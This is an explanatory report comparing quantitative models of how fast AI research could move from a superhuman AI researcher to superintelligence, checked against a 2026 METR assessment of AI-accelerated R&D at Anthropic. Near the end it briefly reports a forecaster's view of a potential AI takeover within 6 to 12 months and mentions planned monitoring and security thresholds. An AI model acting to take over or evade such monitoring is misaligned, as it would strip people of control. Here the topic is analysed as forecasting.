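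The simulated period ends at about the point where the transition from SAR to SIAR begins. Davidson's best guess was that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would then take less than a year. He reasoned that human-level AI would multiply software research more than tenfold, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Ten doublings in a year would be a thousandfold gain if they didn't get harder. That is a bit less than a SIAR needs under Kokotajlo's settings and far less than it needs under Lifland's. But Epoch AI now puts software progress at about tenfold a year, and at that speed the same reasoning gives a much shorter time. Neither calculation accounts for research getting harder, which is what Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about.

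The model's dates have held up less well. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040, but chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Forethought's model of years compressed into one

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper for Forethought starts where the earlier model stopped. A company has just acquired 30 fast AI copies per employee, and its stock of chips stays fixed. The paper estimates how many years of ordinary AI progress the company then makes in one year. This does not require defining a superintelligent researcher, but to get the length of the transition, a reader must decide how many years of ordinary progress the transition represents.

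The model has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Remaining progress before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years' worth | 11 |
| Effect of doubling the researchers, in doublings of the pace | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress. If software improves eight times as fast as usual with no new chips, AI as a whole therefore improves four times as fast. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 3% less time than the one before. The acceleration ends because r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. In the median case, progress begins to slow after software has become a few orders of magnitude more efficient.

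The distance to that limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden start from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training the AI researchers took about 10²⁸. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they estimate that the AIs are 100 to a million times less efficient than a person. They estimate that ideal data and a better learning algorithm could improve a brain's learning by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. Their list of possible improvements went up to 10¹⁴, but they suspected they had counted some gains twice. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress.

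Their simulations give these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

As an example, they describe six years' worth of such progress, which multiplies effective compute by a million. They use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each considerably more capable and thinking 4 times as fast. A company starting with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would end up with 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. The gap in ability between each of these AIs and the best human expert would be about 3 times the gap between the best expert and the median one.

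A SIAR needs only twice that gap. If ability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, a SIAR would arrive after four years' worth of progress, or a 10,000-fold increase. This is between the 1,600-fold and 38,000-fold gains from the AI Futures Model. Interpolating between the table's probabilities gives the company a chance of just under one half of getting there within a year, and about one third of getting there within four months. The company starts a little below a SAR, since its AIs replace average researchers with average ones, so the step from SAR to SIAR might be somewhat quicker. But the calculation depends on one person's estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute would achieve.

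Forethought's model and the third stage of the AI Futures Model are described differently but work in similar ways. In both, one exponent sets how much better software speeds up research, and another sets how much harder it makes further improvements. Progress accelerates if the first exponent is larger. Forethought's median values are 0.3 and 0.25, while Lifland's are 0.248 and 0.315. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because Forethought's model converts every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of additional workers. The AI Futures Project considers that a much less natural unit than research taste, but there are decades of data on what additional researchers achieve.

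Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median in the April 2025 forecast, roughly half the chance that the AI Futures Model gives with Lifland's settings. They also tried a version in which weaker AIs speed up research beforehand and use up some of the easier discoveries, and the broad conclusion stayed the same.

### GATE and growth through investment

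*GATE* (2025) describes a model of the whole economy rather than one company. In its central loop, as Epoch AI explains, investors pay for computing power, which companies use to train and run AIs that automate more work. The economy then produces more, which leaves more to invest. Research also improves chips and algorithms, making computing power cheaper or more effective, but data centers still have to be built. The model makes it expensive to rapidly expand computing power or other equipment such as factories.

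This should produce a slower rise than in a model where software improves itself within one company. When Greenblatt reviewed GATE, he found that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation for the transition. He could not tell which inputs were responsible, so investment may not explain all of the difference.

If the transition takes a few months, the main question is how much a company's software improves on the chips it already has, which GATE leaves out. If it takes five years or more, investment becomes central, and the AI Futures Model's lack of automated chip production is the larger omission. According to the AI Futures Project, neither Davidson's 2023 model nor GATE was meant to describe well what happens after AIs have taken over all the research.

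### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing just the one that governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa thought this made the model hard to understand and too dependent on a poorly defined measure. He spent about 15 hours writing an alternative with 8 parameters, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

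Its main equation is close to the last step of the AI Futures Model:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labor, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AIs can do, which again follows an S-shaped curve. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AIs do 99% of the work, the effective amount of labor is 100 times as large. But Kwa gives labor a small weight. With α at about 0.2, the middle of his range, this 100-fold increase makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. Much of the growth in his simulations comes from additional chips. He assumes their number grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

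The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output and software at least 1,000 times as efficient. Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AIs never do quite all the work and that humans remain the bottleneck. He concluded that AI would become extremely powerful by the mid-2030s if existing trends continued, even if superhuman research taste never caused an explosion.

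He does not use the model to forecast what happens after the SAR. It has no separate variable for research taste, which drives the AI Futures Model from that point on. If superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, the transition would be faster than his equations can produce. The model can also approach the start of the transition but never reach it, because a SAR by definition leaves humans nothing to do and f never reaches 100%.

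### How the models compare

The models' published intervals have different endpoints, so their lengths are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Model's five years include the time to build a SAR. Davidson's "less than a year" starts from AI at the level of human professionals and was a judgment, not a simulation result. For Forethought and the AI Futures Model, the table adds the rough estimates for SAR to SIAR, which depend on the assumptions stated above.

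| Model | Main inputs | What it holds fixed or leaves out | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Human-only years; progress multipliers | Number of chips; training delays | SAR to SIAR: 4 months |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Chips, coding labor and research taste | Preset growth in chips and staff; no automated chip production | Automated coder to ASI: 5 years with Lifland's settings. SAR to SIAR: roughly 3 to 8 months on fixed chips |
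| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute needed; investment; automation | New kinds of AI methods; delays in training and using AI | Human-level AI to superintelligence: less than a year |
| Forethought, 2025 | Initial speed-up; r; limits of software; returns to additional researchers | Number of chips | SAR to SIAR: roughly even odds of less than a year |
| GATE, 2025 | Investment, computing power and automation | Costs that limit how fast capital can grow | Slower than Greenblatt's median expectation |
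| METR, February 2026 | Human labor, chips and the share of tasks automated | Preset growth in chips and staff; no full automation or separate research taste | No forecast past SAR |

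## Checking the estimates against what was measured in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can test these models on the transition itself until a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists. But some also predict how much weaker AIs speed up research, and by late 2026 there were measurements to compare with those predictions. The most important measurement surprised even the forecasters who had expected the fastest progress.

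### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They examined test scores of unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

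METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

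METR's overall judgment, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

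A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models came from a change in how companies train AI, which people could have made without AI help.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career advice group 80,000 Hours, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI help being a cause, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration,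 although it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, and a bigger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main part. That may well be true, but then Ord can't check the rest of the evidence.

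The speed-up is also smaller if one compares Anthropic's models with those of other developers instead of with its own earlier models. If Anthropic was catching up, perhaps by adopting methods that its rivals already used, METR's 80% overstates AI's contribution. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic had tuned its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

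The index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, so it could exaggerate the improvement in ordinary research. It may also miss some progress. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have barely accelerated, even though AI has started solving Millennium Prize Problems.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public from the report, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could still publish its conclusions freely, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

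Anthropic has since supported the conclusion in a filing for its stock market debut. The company had planned to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reached a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August it reported that it was still below the threshold, although METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic says in the filing that it has now crossed the threshold, judging partly by what it expects from its next models. The company was seeking investors and had reason to make its progress look fast, but crossing the threshold also commits it to expensive precautions.

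### Productivity, software progress and overall progress

News coverage of the investigation often reported together that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast and that its employees felt about 12 times as productive. Both figures can be roughly right because they measure different things. The progress multiplier in the forecasts measures a third thing, the speed-up of software progress.

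| Quantity | Estimate for autumn 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of an employee | 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic staff |
| Software progress | 2 to 2.4 times | Calculated from overall progress |
| Overall progress, counting only the part due to AI | 1.7 times | METR's report, as interpreted by the AI Futures Project |

The 1.7 in the last row comes from Lifland and colleagues, and is easy to reproduce. If benchmark progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, progress with AI's contribution alone would be

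1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast. To convert this into software progress, suppose that computing power supplied half of ordinary progress and kept growing at its usual rate. The other half then has to supply all of the increase:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

So software would be improving 2.4 times as fast. If software accounted for two thirds of ordinary progress, as Redwood Research assumes, a software speed-up of 2.05 would be enough. Applying the same 80% to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives software speed-ups of 1.5 to 4.2, while Ord's reading gives 1.6.

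These are the figures to compare with Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers of 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a SAR. They may be slightly too low, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline is a company that uses no AI newer than 2024, whereas METR's baseline runs until October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had better AI than that.

The productivity figure is the least reliable. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that 12 is the average answer from employees who use Anthropic's most capable internal model, double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

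Redwood Research's rule of thumb estimates how much faster software improves by raising the staff's speedup to the power 0.55. If the staff really worked 12 times as fast on the same chips, software would improve 3.9 times as fast and AI overall would improve 2.5 times as fast. For software to improve 2.4 times as fast, the staff would need to work about 5 times as fast.

There are other reasons to discount what people report about their own speed. METR (2025) ran a randomized trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools are far better now, but METR couldn't simply repeat the trial, because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected which tasks they submitted in the follow-up (METR, 2026).

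Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A person may do many more small tasks with AI, including some that were hardly worth doing before, because they now take less effort.

Code output has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and tried several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but a doubling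 or tripling of output would be more consistent with a software speed-up of about 2 than the polls' figure of 12 is.

### Tests of research skill

The pace of progress reflects what people and AIs achieve together. We have to test AIs at the researcher's job, especially at choosing experiments, to find out how close they are to replacing people.

Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test shows how well Claude carries out research rather than how well it decides what to research.

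In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude designed the experiments too. A team of Claude agents studied how a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between how well the weaker AI performs alone and how well the stronger one performs when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

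Claude has also become more reliable in employees' everyday coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and employees may have given it different tasks as it improved.

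Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on decisions from its researchers' daily work. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, winning half the time does not mean that Claude was as good as the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage.

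Even a much higher win rate would not show that an AI had become a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). A SIAR's taste has to be worth roughly 10 times the best human's, and the judge decided only whose step was better, not by how much.

According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish in early 2026, but by August it did about a quarter, still under human supervision. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports, however, that METR found AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

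Anthropic considered people still better than AIs at choosing which problems matter and at recognizing dead-end approaches. So far, this fits the assumption behind most of the modeling that research taste will be the last skill to reach the human level. If people keep this advantage until AIs match them at everything else, the first SAR will have little head start on the way to a SIAR.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

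Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In the new forecasts, every forecaster thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) would exist before 2028.

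METR's report was the biggest single reason. The group's August forecasts had come from the AI Futures Model, which simulates a company's research with many different combinations of settings. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, AI was making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 in fewer than 4% of the simulated histories. The *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought too fast, reaches that level about five months later. (As the blog Second Thoughts had noted, the scenario's authors had earlier estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as it predicted.)

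To update the model, the group kept its equations and settings, and threw out every simulated history that did not match 1.7 in November 2026. In the histories that remained, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The group also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
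| The speed-up gained per point on the capability index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Employees' self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027, on one condition |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. First, it lets AI speed up research further along the way, which most of the simpler methods do not. Second, the simulated AIs usually need good research taste to be helping so much already. In the median remaining history, their taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions became slower, because AI's help was then growing less steeply than in most histories that reach 1.7 by November.

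The date depends on the shape of the curve, and two curves that fit both of those figures exactly can give dates about a year apart. If computing power supplies half of ordinary progress, overall speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.7 mean software speed-ups of 1.4 and 2.4. Suppose that a SAR makes software progress 25 times as fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in 2025. If the software speed-up keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, it reaches 25 around January 2029. But since a speed-up of 1 means no help at all, one could argue that only the part above 1 should grow exponentially. That part rose from 0.4 to 1.4, and if it keeps growing at that rate, the total reaches 25 around the end of 2027.

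The agreement between the methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from Anthropic's recent acceleration, automation or staff polls. If much of Anthropic's 2026 progress came from catching up or from one large training run, most of the dates are too early.

The filter, for its part, treats 1.7 as though somebody had measured it exactly. Before the report, the model considered such a high value very unlikely, so an error in the measurement is a serious alternative. Suppose that METR had a 90% chance of reporting a high figure if the true one was high, and a 10% chance if it was not. Someone who fully trusted Kokotajlo's version of the model, with its 4%, should then conclude that the true figure was high with a probability of only about 27%:

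0.04 × 0.9 / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.27

The group instead concluded that its model had been wrong. That is reasonable, since the model rested on many guesses and other evidence supported the same conclusion. But if the model failed to predict the acceleration, its forecast of what comes next is also hard to trust. The filtered histories come from the extreme end of a distribution that the group no longer believes, and February 2027 is earlier than any estimate from the simpler methods.

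The group looked for explanations in the model's settings and structure, and calls its analysis highly preliminary. One of its top candidates is that the model underestimates how much AIs speed up coding when they are nearly good enough to count as automated coders. In the model, the coding tasks that humans still do hold back all the others. If people can work around those tasks better than the model assumes, for example by dropping the least important ones, AIs would provide much of the benefit of full automation before they reached it. A SAR might then be no closer than the group thought in August, even though AI is helping more than expected. If the model instead underestimated the AIs' research taste, a SAR would be much closer.

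Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put a SAR sometime in 2027. The prediction holds only if AI can keep accelerating its own improvement without additional chips (a software-only singularity). In the group's model with Lifland's December 2025 settings, the corresponding loop through research taste sped up in 38% of simulations. For a forecaster who still accepts that figure, Davidson's date describes the faster cases, not the median one.

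### Reactions from other forecasters

Some other forecasters shortened their estimates just as sharply. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the situation in three days of talks and with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano's view as very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. This view makes a transition from SAR to SIAR that lasts years seem unlikely, but it is not a forecast of that transition, since AIs might be able to take over before they reach either milestone or might need to be much more capable than both.

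Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

Mowshowitz changed his mind much less. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He puts the chance of a SAR that year at somewhat below 50%, although he would be surprised if companies didn't have something close to one by the end of 2028 without having done anything to slow down. He is cautious because the observations are noisy and because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates change the date a lot. The two curves through the same pair of measurements are an example of the second problem.

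He also thinks that anyone who had to change their forecast a lot because of the report had been ignoring what the companies said about their own progress. But the companies have an interest in sounding advanced, and no outside investigator with access to internal data had checked their claims on this scale before, so it was reasonable for a forecaster to give the same claim more weight after METR had examined it.

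All of the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which became a real possibility in 2026. On September 12, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it. Christiano and the AI Futures Project also want development paused or slowed. If that happens, a SAR could arrive years after 2027, and the delay would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the research.

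### What evidence from before a SAR implies about the time after it

The new dates imply a short transition. A TED-AI can do AI research, so it should rarely arrive before a SAR. Someone who gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and a TED-AI a 50% chance is therefore giving the TED-AI about a 71% chance (0.5 / 0.7) of arriving before 2028 if the SAR does. In that case, they would arrive only months apart unless the SAR came very early in 2027. The old estimate of four months from SAR to SIAR fits within that gap, as do the three to eight months from the AI Futures Model's equations with chips held fixed.

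However, these dates are not independent evidence for a short transition. METR's measurement gives some evidence of how much AI helps now, and the rest comes from the model. In the model, AIs that help a lot before the SAR tend to help a lot afterwards too, so keeping only the histories with a large early speed-up also favors fast transitions. METR's measurement doesn't test this link.

The present speed-up can settle little of the dispute over computing power. If research needed labor and chips in fixed proportions, more productive researchers would not have sped it up at all. An elasticity of substitution near zero is therefore hard to reconcile with a software speed-up of around 2, provided that METR is right about how much of it is due to AI. But the elasticities in dispute all give nearly the same speed-up today. The table applies the economists' production function, with half the weight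 on computing power, to a staff with 4 or 12 times its former labor and to a SAR workforce with 900 times.

| Elasticity | 4 times the labor | 12 times the labor | 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 30 |

A software speed-up of 2.4 is possible at every elasticity in the table except zero. It would take about 6 times the labor at an elasticity of 1, and about 9 times at 0.71. Telling these two elasticities apart would require knowing how productive Anthropic's employees are to within a few tens of percent, but the employees' own estimates went from 4 to 12 in about seven months. The difference matters because a SAR would speed up research about 5 times at an elasticity of 0.71 and 30 times at 1.

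METR's search for bottlenecks has a similar limit. METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident in the result. Even if METR is right, a company that has enough chips for its present research may not have enough for 900 times the labor. If a SAR arrived in the second half of 2027, much of the transition would also fall outside the 12 months METR considered.

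The human-only time is harder to check now than it was in 2025. Leading companies no longer do research without AI help, so nobody can observe how fast human researchers would progress on their own. That pace now has to be estimated by dividing the observed pace by the speedup from AI, and METR's range for the overall speedup alone runs from 1.3 to 3.
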